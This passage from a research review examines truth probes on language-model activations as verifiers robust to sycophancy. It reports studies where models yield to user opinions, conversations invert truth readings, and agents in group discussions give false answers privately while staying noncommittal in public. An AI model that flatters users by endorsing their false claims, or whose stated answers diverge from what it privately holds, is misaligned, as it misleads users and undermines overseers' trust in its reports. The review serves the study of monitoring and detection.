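Changing the wording of the claim itself can also weaken a reading. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, fitted more than 2,000 probes to ten models from four families. They altered the claims with typos, stray punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and inverted word order in the style of Yoda. They also negated claims and reversed the labels to match.

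To estimate how unlike the model's training text a claim had become, they used perplexity. For a claim of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers checked the measure on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that claims with high perplexity contained word sequences rarer in that data.

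The researchers fitted a new probe to each altered dataset, so a low score means the probe could not separate true from false claims even with labelled examples of the new wording. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on simple claims started at 0.96 or higher. It fell on all four datasets as perplexity rose, and fastest on MMLU. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, had the steepest decline with a nonlinear probe, and Gemma-3-4B had almost none.

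When Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether a claim was true, the probability it gave to "true" lost accuracy faster than either kind of probe, though this output-based method became slightly more robust in larger models. The separability of true and false claims also declined about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in their standard form as on the full set. A correct answer to a benchmark question is therefore weak evidence that the truth value will remain readable when a user words the claim differently.

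Perplexity does not fully explain the drops in AUROC, since translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered AUROC markedly. Negation affected neither when the researchers fitted a new nonlinear probe, so the earlier failures on claims with "not" probably came from the probes rather than the model's representations. AUROC fell little for claims about sociology and marketing but quickly for those about world history, perhaps because the history questions were long. Subjects that resembled the training text more closely were not consistently more robust.

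Some of the alterations may also have removed information. A typo in a city's name can make it unclear which city the claim is about, so it can be reasonable for a model not to represent the claim as true. The experiment also did not include user opinions. "I believe this is true" is ordinary English, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain why readings fail after a user says it.

### Which facts hold steady

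Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied which facts a model still accepts when its context fills up with statements that are not true of the real world. They tested 21 open models on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some of the added statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

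The researchers put 100 such statements before a question about a real fact. They then calculated the retraction rate, the share of true statements that a model had previously called true but no longer did. For city locations, the median rate was 0.51 to 0.53 after statements with invented names and 0.17 to 0.27 after fictional ones. For word definitions, it was 0.49 to 0.67 after statements with invented names and 0.29 to 0.34 after fictional ones. None of the added statements was evidence about the real facts, so an ideal verifier would have ignored them. However, the models could also answer "neither true nor false". A model that switched to this answer may have become more cautious without accepting a falsehood.

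A probe version of the test gave much lower retraction rates, below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for definitions. In this version, the model never read the invented statements as context. Dies and colleagues instead labelled them "true" in the probe's training data, refitted the probe, and applied it to the same activations as before. The low rates show that a truth probe tolerates some odd training labels. They do not show that the activations were steadier than the answers, or how a conversation affects a reading.

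Many of the facts that models retracted were ambiguous, such as whether Lima is in the United States (there is a Lima in Ohio), and others were borderline, such as whether a violin is a string. Facts with rare words such as "ptomaine" and "nard" were unstable in 15 of the 21 models, those with technical terms in 12, and medical claims that hold only for some patients or subtypes in 10. A language model proposed these themes and the researchers reviewed them, so they are only suggestive. They do fit Bayes' rule, which implies that a model should give up facts more readily when it is less sure of them.

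### Conversations that reverse a reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a conversation can invert the truth reading for its own topic while leaving the readings for other facts unchanged. Most of their experiments used Gemma-3-27B. They wrote yes/no questions, appended each possible answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic probe then used those activations to score whether the answer was factual.

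They summarised the results with a margin score,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and the sum covers all the questions. If the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −1 for "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", the question adds 3 to the margin. A negative margin means that the probe tends to prefer the wrong answers.

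In the first test, a short exchange, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers, and two examples of such answers followed. The announcement alone greatly reduced the margin for science questions, and adding the examples made it negative. Qwen3-14B showed the same reversal. The probe had been trained only on ordinary prompts, so this could be another case of aliasing. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe with opposite-day prompts in the training data, labelled by factual truth.

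They then applied the sturdier probe to two longer conversations, neither written by Gemma. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations for general science questions but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. The percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly, shown below, changed in a similar way.

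| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | Not tested | Not tested | 0 |

This pattern would be hard for a verifier to detect. A builder might check a probe during a conversation by testing it on a few questions with known answers. In the chakras conversation, the probe would have passed that check and still scored the wrong answers about chakras higher than the right ones. To catch the error, the control questions would have to be about the same topic as the claim.

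The inversion was already present at about layer 24 to 26, the first layers where the probe identified factual answers reliably, and it persisted through the later layers, so reading a different layer would not have helped. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, did worse still, often falling below chance even on general facts after a conversation. The inversion also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B model, and the 4B model showed little change.

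The evidence has gaps, however. Lampinen and colleagues used few conversations, and people disagree about the factual answers to some of the questions about machine consciousness, though the answers to the chakras questions are less disputed. The probe scored answers rather than bare claims, and its training data separated truth from behaviour only through opposite day. They also did not fit a new probe on examples from the conversations, so the correct answers may have remained readable along another direction.

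### Playing a part

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the inversions as role-play, in which the activations reflect what is true according to the role the model is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. A scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that it is conscious and the other denying it, supports this particularly well. The readings swung back and forth with each change of speaker, which would not happen if the underlying knowledge had changed lastingly.

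Plainly fictional text had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, readings on that topic hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test changed the readings somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. Telling a story about a claim evidently affects the readings less than speaking as someone who asserts it.

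Leaving the role did not fully restore the reading. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message asking the model to review its replies for problems, and then a reply in which the model criticised them. The margin for chakra questions rose substantially but stayed below zero. The margin for general facts fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

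A role does not always change the reading this much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe to compare false claims that a character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, with ones the character would have rejected. When a prompt described the character, Llama took on the identity every time, but the probe's readings changed little.

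When the model spoke in character, falsehoods the character would have accepted kept higher truth scores than those the character would have rejected, for all 15 characters. Training Llama on 300 replies in character raised the scores of the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A model can therefore speak as Darwin while its activations still largely separate modern truth from falsehood.

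Differences between the two studies could explain their results. Sturgeon and colleagues told the model who it was, or gave it facts about the character's life, whereas the chakras conversation contained claims about the topic that appeared to be the model's own. An agreeable model that has already repeated a user's false claim is closer to the chakras case. The studies also used different models and subjects, and nobody has tested both kinds of role with the same probe. The position where the researchers read the activations seems to matter less, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own turn.

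### False answers given only in private

Both the role-play account and the hope for a probe-based verifier suggest that a model may hold the right answer while voicing the wrong one. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite in group discussions. They questioned the agents without reading any activations, so their results concern what models answer in private, not what a probe would find.

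In each trial, ten copies of a model discussed one factual question for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of them were adversaries that kept asserting the same plausible false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate call hidden from the group. They used six models and 143 questions, chosen so that the false answer almost never came up without an adversary.

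The share of ordinary agents that ended with the false answer was 0.6% with no adversary, 44.8% with one and 60.5% with three. Most of this change did not appear in the discussion. With three adversaries, agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. In one discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born (Amsterdam), an agent asked the others why they disagreed, though it privately answered "Orchies", the adversaries' choice, both before and after that message.

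The agents might have been reporting what the group thought, so Huang and colleagues asked again, this time for each agent's own view. The agents kept 86% of their false answers. Knowing the fact beforehand gave them little protection. Two of the models knew the same 85% of facts in one dataset, but with three adversaries, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer on 80% of those facts and HY3 on 25%.

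The private question was not neutral, because it came with the last five rounds of discussion, including the adversaries' messages. An agent might have answered "Amsterdam" again if the researchers had left the discussion out. A probe that tracked the private answer would have been wrong more often than the public messages were. One that tracked the fact would have revealed which agents gave mistaken private answers. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model, so researchers could repeat the discussions and read its activations to find out whether a probe tracks the private answer or the fact.

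## Building and testing a verifier that reads activations

A verifier can score a claim within a conversation or on its own. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) takes the second approach and defines the truth score as a function of the claim's text, without the surrounding context or the original request. This prevents a user's opinion from affecting the activations. Asking the model about the claim alone also prevents the opinion from affecting its verdict, so a probe has to outperform this simpler method as well as the verdict changed by the opinion.

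### From a claim to a decision

A probe can score a claim in isolation only if the claim makes sense without its context. The pipeline in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used a language model to split long texts into single claims. For plots of books and films, that model first rewrote each sentence to make sense without the ones before it. The pipeline then ran each claim separately through the model being tested, after a prompt that named the claim's subject, and a logistic probe read the last token's activations at a middle layer. A claim like "this dose is safe for her" is harder to isolate because its truth depends on a patient described several messages earlier. The builder has to either copy the facts about her into the claim or probe the claim within the conversation, with the user's opinions still in the context.

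The best layer to read depends on the model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tested every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The best layer was 64% to 80% of the way through the network, and the last layer was worse at every size. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found the best layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B nearer the middle, between layers 13 and 18 of 32 on ordinary text. Using one layer per model for all datasets would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.02. In Llama, a stated opinion takes effect in many of the same layers, so when a claim is read in its original context, choosing which token to read protects better against the opinion's influence than choosing which layer.

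Wu and Wei also tested a probe that reads every layer at every token, smooths the resulting scores and keeps the highest. High scores indicate falsehood. An opinion after the claim cannot lower a peak already reached, but it can create a new one. An opinion before the claim can change all the scores. This probe also needs more data. On plain factual statements, it outperformed the single-token probe only once it had about 10,000 labels in the larger Qwen2.5 models and about 32,000 in the smaller ones.

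A probability of 0.5 is the usual cut-off, but a verifier may also decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs c times as much as no answer, with c at least 2. If the probe gives the claim a probability p of being true, answering "true" has an expected cost of c(1 − p), so the verifier should do so only if

p > 1 − 1/c,

and should answer "false" only if p < 1/c. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as none, the cut-offs are 0.8 and 0.2. The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true, and a new framing can upset this even when the ranking survives.

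The reliability of a verifier's "false" labels also depends on how many of the claims are false. Suppose a verifier is right about 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, and ten claims in every hundred are false. It will label 18 claims false, and nine of those will be true. Researchers usually test probes on sets in which half the claims are false, which makes this problem hard to see.

When the probe and the verdict disagree, the verifier should check further before reporting either, for example by asking the model about the claim again in neutral words. If the new verdict matches the probe, the verifier can report it. If the new verdict matches the first one, the verifier should decline to answer or search for evidence. Agreement between the probe and the verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct if the opinion could have influenced both.

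### Training claims that separate truth from opinion

In earlier experiments, fitting the probe on neutral and framed claims together made it work again. Each framed claim, whether true or false, needs to appear once with a user who believes it and once with a user who doesn't.

| Claimed capital of Australia | True? | User's opinion | User right? | Verdict of a model that yields | Verdict of a model that resists |
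|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | It is true | Yes | "True" | "True" |
| Canberra | Yes | It is false | No | "False" | "True" |
| Sydney | No | It is true | No | "True" | "False" |
| Sydney | No | It is false | Yes | "False" | "False" |

With labels for literal truth, a probe gets only two of the four rows right if it tracks the user's opinion, whether the user is right, or the verdict of a model that always yields to the user. Fitting therefore favours a direction that encodes the truth value itself.

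The last column shows a weakness of the design. If the model resists every user, its verdict matches the truth in all four rows, so adding opinions has not separated the verdict from the truth. The builder then needs to apply stronger pressure or add claims that the model gets wrong without any pressure. The builder can record the verdict for every row and weight the rows so that the four combinations of truth and verdict count equally. If one combination is nearly empty, the builder cannot tell from the data whether the probe reads the truth or the verdict.

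The failures described earlier suggest a few more precautions. The training set should include negated claims, opinions placed before and after the claim, and irrelevant sentences of similar length. All versions of a fact should go into the same data split, since a probe could otherwise recognise a fact from training. A classifier given only the words should do no better than chance.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) applies a similar crossed design to behaviour. It presents the same items with different user stances, and repeats them in the voice of a casual friend, with no persona, and with a request for an expert's honest assessment. This helps separate the effect of the user's stance from that of one particular prompt.

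### How model size and labels limit the error

Wu and Wei, at the University of Washington and Anthropic, measured how accurate a truth probe can become. They built minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, the true sentence "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with the false sentence "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The facts come from the Wikidata database and cover 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party. Each false answer is the true answer for another subject, so the answer alone is a poor clue to the label. The subjects range from famous to obscure, and no relation appears in both the training and the test data.

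They fitted probes on 20 base models from five families, with between 32 and a million labelled examples, and defined the error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe fell from 0.18 in the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the 72B model. For a model with N billion parameters, the fitted curve is

E(N) = A · N^(−α),

where A is about 0.15 and α about 0.22. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. In the other four families, the factor ranged from 0.76 to 0.93.

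With a limited number of labels, D, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

The 0.5 is the error from guessing, and B is about 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the fraction approaches 0 and the error approaches E(N). The 7B model has 7.6 billion parameters, so its E(N) is 0.15 × 7.6^(−0.22), or about 0.096. With 10,000 labels, the fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 2.76), or 0.11, and the predicted error is 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11, or 0.14.

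The second formula is rough, missing the Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst. The laws are most useful for planning, because a builder can fit them on small models and estimate how the next larger one will perform. Estimates of the next model's lowest error were within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which a verifier would more likely use, had lower errors than the base models at every size. With 100,000 labels, their error was 13% to 40% lower. The evidence that truth was easier to read in base models came from sycophantic replies, whereas this result comes from plain statements. Both results could hold if later training makes truth easier to read in ordinary cases but harder to read when the model is under pressure.

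### The same facts with a user who believes them

For their sycophancy task, Wu and Wei turned the statements into short conversations. A user proposes an answer, and the assistant agrees with a fixed reply such as "Yes, that's right." The label is 1 if the assistant agrees with a false answer. The user's message follows one of ten formats, including a hesitant guess, a request for confirmation, a confident assertion, a professor's introduction, an appeal to years of teaching the subject and a complaint about a stressful family argument. Four of the formats come from earlier sycophancy research.

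The table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed to reduce its error to a given level in the Qwen2.5 models. A dash means that a million labels were not enough.

| Model | Truth, error 0.15 | Truth, error 0.10 | Sycophancy, error 0.10 | Sycophancy, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8,500 | – | 2,800 | – |
| 7B | 16,000 | – | 3,000 | – |
| 14B | 3,700 | 17,000 | 2,100 | 20,000 |
| 32B | 6,800 | 9,900 | 1,100 | 2,700 |
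| 72B | 790 | 2,900 | 780 | 2,200 |

For sycophancy, α was 0.41, so each doubling of model size cut the error by a quarter. The curve gives the 72B model an error of about 0.02.

The two tasks use different facts, so the lower errors do not mean that an opinion makes truth easier to read. For sycophancy, Wu and Wei kept only the pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, judged correctly, about one in eight. They expected larger models to know these facts as well. But a model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would judge a quarter of the pairs correctly, so the small model may have judged some of the remaining pairs correctly by chance. This filter is much weaker than one that requires stable answers from the model under test.

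A clear strength of the task for testing a verifier is that the assistant agrees in every example, so the probe cannot rely on the verdict. In the models from 14B upwards, the probe could still identify the user's false claims with an AUROC of at least 0.95, even though both speakers had endorsed them. This supports the view that a truth signal can coexist with agreement. However, as in the experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the researchers supplied the agreeing reply, and the model may not have given it on its own.

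The labels also leave open what the probe has learned. "The claim is false" and "the user is wrong" share a single label because the user sincerely asserts every claim. Only the format "I don't think the answer is X" could separate whether the user is mistaken from whether X is incorrect. In this format, the label is 1 when X is the correct answer, since the user has wrongly rejected it. The task therefore trains a detector of mistaken users, and a verifier that scores X itself would need the opposite label in this format. Wu and Wei report results for the ten formats together, so a failure in this one could go unnoticed. All ten formats also appear in both the training and the test data, so the results provide little evidence about how the probe would perform when a user applies pressure in a different way.

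### Results on verification data

Wikidata statements are tidier than the claims people want checked. Aiersilan tested probes on FEVER, a set of claims that annotators marked as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. The models were compressed to 4 bits per parameter to run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

| Model | AUROC, linear probe | Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.955 | 85.8% |
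| Mistral-7B | 0.960 | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.921 | 82.1% |

A small neural network did about as well as the linear probe. Methods that sample several answers and measure how much the answers differ performed at chance, which Aiersilan attributes to the design of the test. These methods measure the model's uncertainty about a prompt without using the supplied claim.

The FEVER scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Aiersilan used 400 claims, 80 of them for testing, and reports results from the layer with the highest AUROC. The training and test claims came from the same dataset, and none came with a user's opinion. Wu and Wei found that a classifier using only words could separate the labels in all 14 public safety datasets where they could run this check, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. FEVER was not among them, but a builder should run the same check on it before attributing a high score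 to the model's knowledge.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* used probes to select training data, with the goal of making three 7B models write more accurately about people, plots and medical terms. The models first wrote their own texts. One version of the training data kept the claims that a probe scored as true, and another kept the claims that a separate program found to be supported by a Wikipedia text. For all three models and all three subjects, training on the probe's selection produced more accurate writing than training on the other selection, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points. In biographies by Mistral-7B, 76.6% of claims were correct after training on the probe's selection, compared with 69.5% for the other selection and 29.6% without training.

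The claims the probe selected were less accurate than those selected with the documents, so the probe was not the better fact-checker. According to the paper, models learn to write accurately from claims that match information they already contain, and the probe picks out such claims. The selected claims also tended to be less detailed. This selection is an advantage for the probe's intended purpose, but a verifier biased toward familiar, vague claims will do badly on specific ones.

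The document-checking program supplied the training labels for these probes. In a separate test, it agreed with human annotators on about 83% of claims. The probe for Llama-2-7B labelled every claim from Wikipedia biographies as unsupported, although the researchers treated all of them as correct. A builder should therefore check how many true claims a probe accepts from each new source, as well as how it ranks them.

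### Comparing a claim with its rival

Even when scores rank claims well, it can be hard to choose a cutoff between "true" and "false". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a reason for this in the MLPs (*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*). Each MLP's output is a sum of thousands of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a strength that depends on the input. For a few of these vectors, the strength at the end of an answer indicates whether the answer is correct.

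The researchers examined the best such vector on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics. Within a question, its strength was consistently higher or consistently lower for the correct answer, depending on the vector. But the general level differed from question to question, so the pooled strengths for correct and incorrect answers overlapped widely. For example, if the strengths are 5 and 4 for the correct and incorrect answers to one question, and 2 and 1 for another, the correct answer has the higher strength in both questions, but no single cut-off separates 5 and 2 from 4 and 1.

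These were single vectors rather than trained probes, but a trained probe showed the same weakness on the question about the Volvo B58. A verifier should therefore score "Canberra is the capital of Australia" alongside "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and look at the difference:

d = s(claim) − s(rival).

If the context adds the same amount to the scores of a claim and its rival, the difference between them doesn't change. To find rival claims, the verifier can sample several answers to the neutral question, or negate the original claim if the probe handles negation.

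Comparing the scores of two claims does not cancel the effect of a user's opinion about only one of them. If the user endorses Sydney, and endorsement raises a claim's score more than truth does, the comparison picks the wrong city. The verifier could put the same endorsement before each claim, but a builder who can rewrite the opinion could also just delete it. The comparison also picks a claim when both are false, so the verifier still needs to decline to answer when the difference in scores is below a set minimum.

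### A test protocol

A fair test has to fix everything before introducing the new framings, then report results in a way that shows whether the probe merely follows the user.

1. Ask the model about every claim neutrally, in several wordings, and sort the claims into those it reliably gets right, those it reliably gets wrong and those on which it wavers. Keep all three groups.
2. Fit the probe on some framings, choose the layer, token and cut-offs on separate validation claims, and freeze them all.
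3. Apply the frozen probe to framings absent from training, including a presupposition, an irrelevant sentence and a conversation about the claim's own topic.
4. For each framing, report the flip rate, which is the share of correct neutral verdicts that turn incorrect. Report the probe's AUROC and accuracy separately for users who are right and users who are wrong, and its accuracy on the flipped claims.
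5. Compare the probe with a text-only classifier and with the model's own verdict after removing the opinion.
6. If the frozen probe fails, fit a new one on the new framing to find out whether the truth is still readable.

The FrameRef dataset already covers some of the held-out framings. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) released it in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. It rewords 191,817 claims from FEVER and a related dataset in five styles: appeals to authority, appeals to general agreement, and emotional, sensational or prestigious wording. One language model wrote the new versions, and another rejected about 8% of them for changing the meaning. Claims that rely on the same Wikipedia page stay in the same data split, so a probe cannot benefit from having seen a fact in training.

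In 2,400 human judgments, acceptance of false claims varied with the framing style, while responses to true claims showed no reliable difference. But the automatic check on meaning is not strict enough to rely on alone. One of the paper's examples rewords "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" to say only that he was born in Texas. If the original had named Houston, the same rewording would have turned a false claim into a true one. FrameRef also includes no users who believe or disbelieve a claim, so the builder has to add them.

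### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A builder has 1,000 claims, half of them true. The model judges 800 correctly when asked neutrally. When a user states the wrong opinion, 320 of those 800 verdicts flip, a flip rate of 40%, and 20 of the other 200 become correct, which leaves 500 correct verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of five methods in percent.

| Method | User wrong | User right | Half of users right | 90% of users right |
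|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, opinion in the prompt | 50 | 92 | 71 | 87.8 |
| Frozen probe, opinion in the prompt | 70 | 86 | 78 | 84.4 |
| Verdict, opinion removed | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Frozen probe, opinion removed | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Repeating the user's opinion | 0 | 100 | 50 | 90 |

When the user is wrong, the probe beats the verdict by 20 points, but removing the user's opinion does better still and requires no probe. A paper that reported only the comparison between probe and verdict could present the probe as a remedy for sycophancy.

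The last column shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure. If 90% of users are right, repeating whatever the user says beats every other method, and the verdict that follows the opinion comes second. Neither is useful for finding out whether a particular user is mistaken. A better measure is the lower of a method's accuracies in the first two columns, which is 0% for repeating the opinion, 50% for the verdict and 70% for the probe.

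How often the probe is right when it disagrees with the verdict also depends on the mix of users. Suppose that when users are wrong, the probe and the verdict disagree on 300 of the 1,000 claims, and the probe is right on 250 of those. When users are right, the two disagree on 100, and the probe is right on 20. If half of all users are right, the probe is right in 270 of 400 disagreements, or 68%. If 90% are right, 1,000 requests produce about 120 disagreements, and the probe is right in only 43 of them, or 36%. Always trusting the probe would improve accuracy in the first case and reduce it in the second, so disagreement should lead to another check.

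Finally, the probe scores two points higher than the verdict when both work without the opinion. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, only the probe is right on 60 and only the verdict is right on 40. The standard error of the difference is about √(60 + 40) / 1,000, or one percentage point, so a gap of two points is barely distinguishable from chance. A test with 80 claims, as in Aiersilan's FEVER experiment, could not detect it.

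### Asking again without the opinion

Removing the opinion needs no activations, labels or training. It takes one more short run of the model, and anyone can do it with a commercial system. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who already word their questions neutrally to avoid revealing the answer they hope for.

Models can lean towards "yes" or "no" even when the question is neutral, so the verifier should also ask about the claim's negation and decline to answer if the two verdicts conflict. It must also ask the neutral question in a fresh conversation, unlike Huang and colleagues, who put private questions to agents in group discussions.

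A weaker alternative is to leave the opinion in place and add an instruction. Shapira and colleagues used two such instructions as baselines. One was to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. The other was to treat the claim as a hypothesis and not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back. Any comparison with a probe should include these baselines, although instructions to judge independently had mixed results in the tests on Chinese models. With open weights, a builder could also disable the attention heads that carry the opinion, but would have to find them separately in each model.

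A probe might still help in three situations. One is when the meaning of a claim depends on the conversation, as with a claim about the dose for a particular patient, and the builder cannot separate the relevant facts from the user's opinions. The probe then has to work under pressure from those opinions, where the evidence for it is weakest. The builder would need to train it on similar conversations and test it on control questions about the same topic.

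A probe might also find the claims that need checking. Re-asking works only after someone has noticed that a question assumes something doubtful. The model already computes activations for every sentence, so a probe can scan a whole conversation with little extra computation and flag suspicious passages for a neutral check. A false alarm would then lead to a second question rather than a wrong answer. The probe that Davide and Collovà trained missed too many accepted falsehoods to be relied on for a final verdict, but it could be useful as a first filter.

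The remaining possibility is that a probe judges neutral claims more accurately than the model answers neutral questions. Gekhman and colleagues found a large advantage of this kind when ranking candidate answers. If so, the probe complements removing the user's opinion, because it gives better access to what the model has learned rather than helping it resist the user.

### Claims that a probe cannot settle

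None of these designs can supply a fact that the model lacks. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that uses small language models and searches the live web, which reached 76.4% accuracy on the AVeriTeC benchmark. Without any evidence, GPT-4o reached 53.2% and Qwen3-4B 52.0%. These figures are for the models' verdicts, and a probe of their activations might have done somewhat better, but it probably would not have closed a gap of more than 20 points. However, search can add a delay of up to several seconds per claim, and each stage can introduce errors, according to *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*. It is sensible to use the model's own knowledge for familiar, stable facts and web search for everything else.

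It is hard to know which facts are familiar to the model. If the training data didn't cover a claim's subject, a well-calibrated probe should give a score near the middle of its range, and the verifier can decline to answer. A learned misconception is harder to catch, because the probe and a neutral question may both give the same wrong answer. The test protocol includes accuracy on claims that the model reliably gets wrong, which shows how often the verifier confirms an error that no user suggested.

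A probe can also give high scores to outdated claims. The model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so a claim about who holds an office can score high years after that person has left it, because the claim was true in the training text. A verifier should use a search to check claims about current office-holders, prices, records and laws, whatever the probe's score.

Customers of a commercial model usually cannot access its activations. They can run the claim through an open-weight model instead, and Aiersilan's experiments show that modest hardware is enough for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the smaller model may encode less factual knowledge, and its activations cannot show whether the commercial model had internally represented the user's mistake as false. Whoever builds the probe must also refit it for every new model and retest it on each framing, because neither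 the direction nor the cut-off transfers between models.
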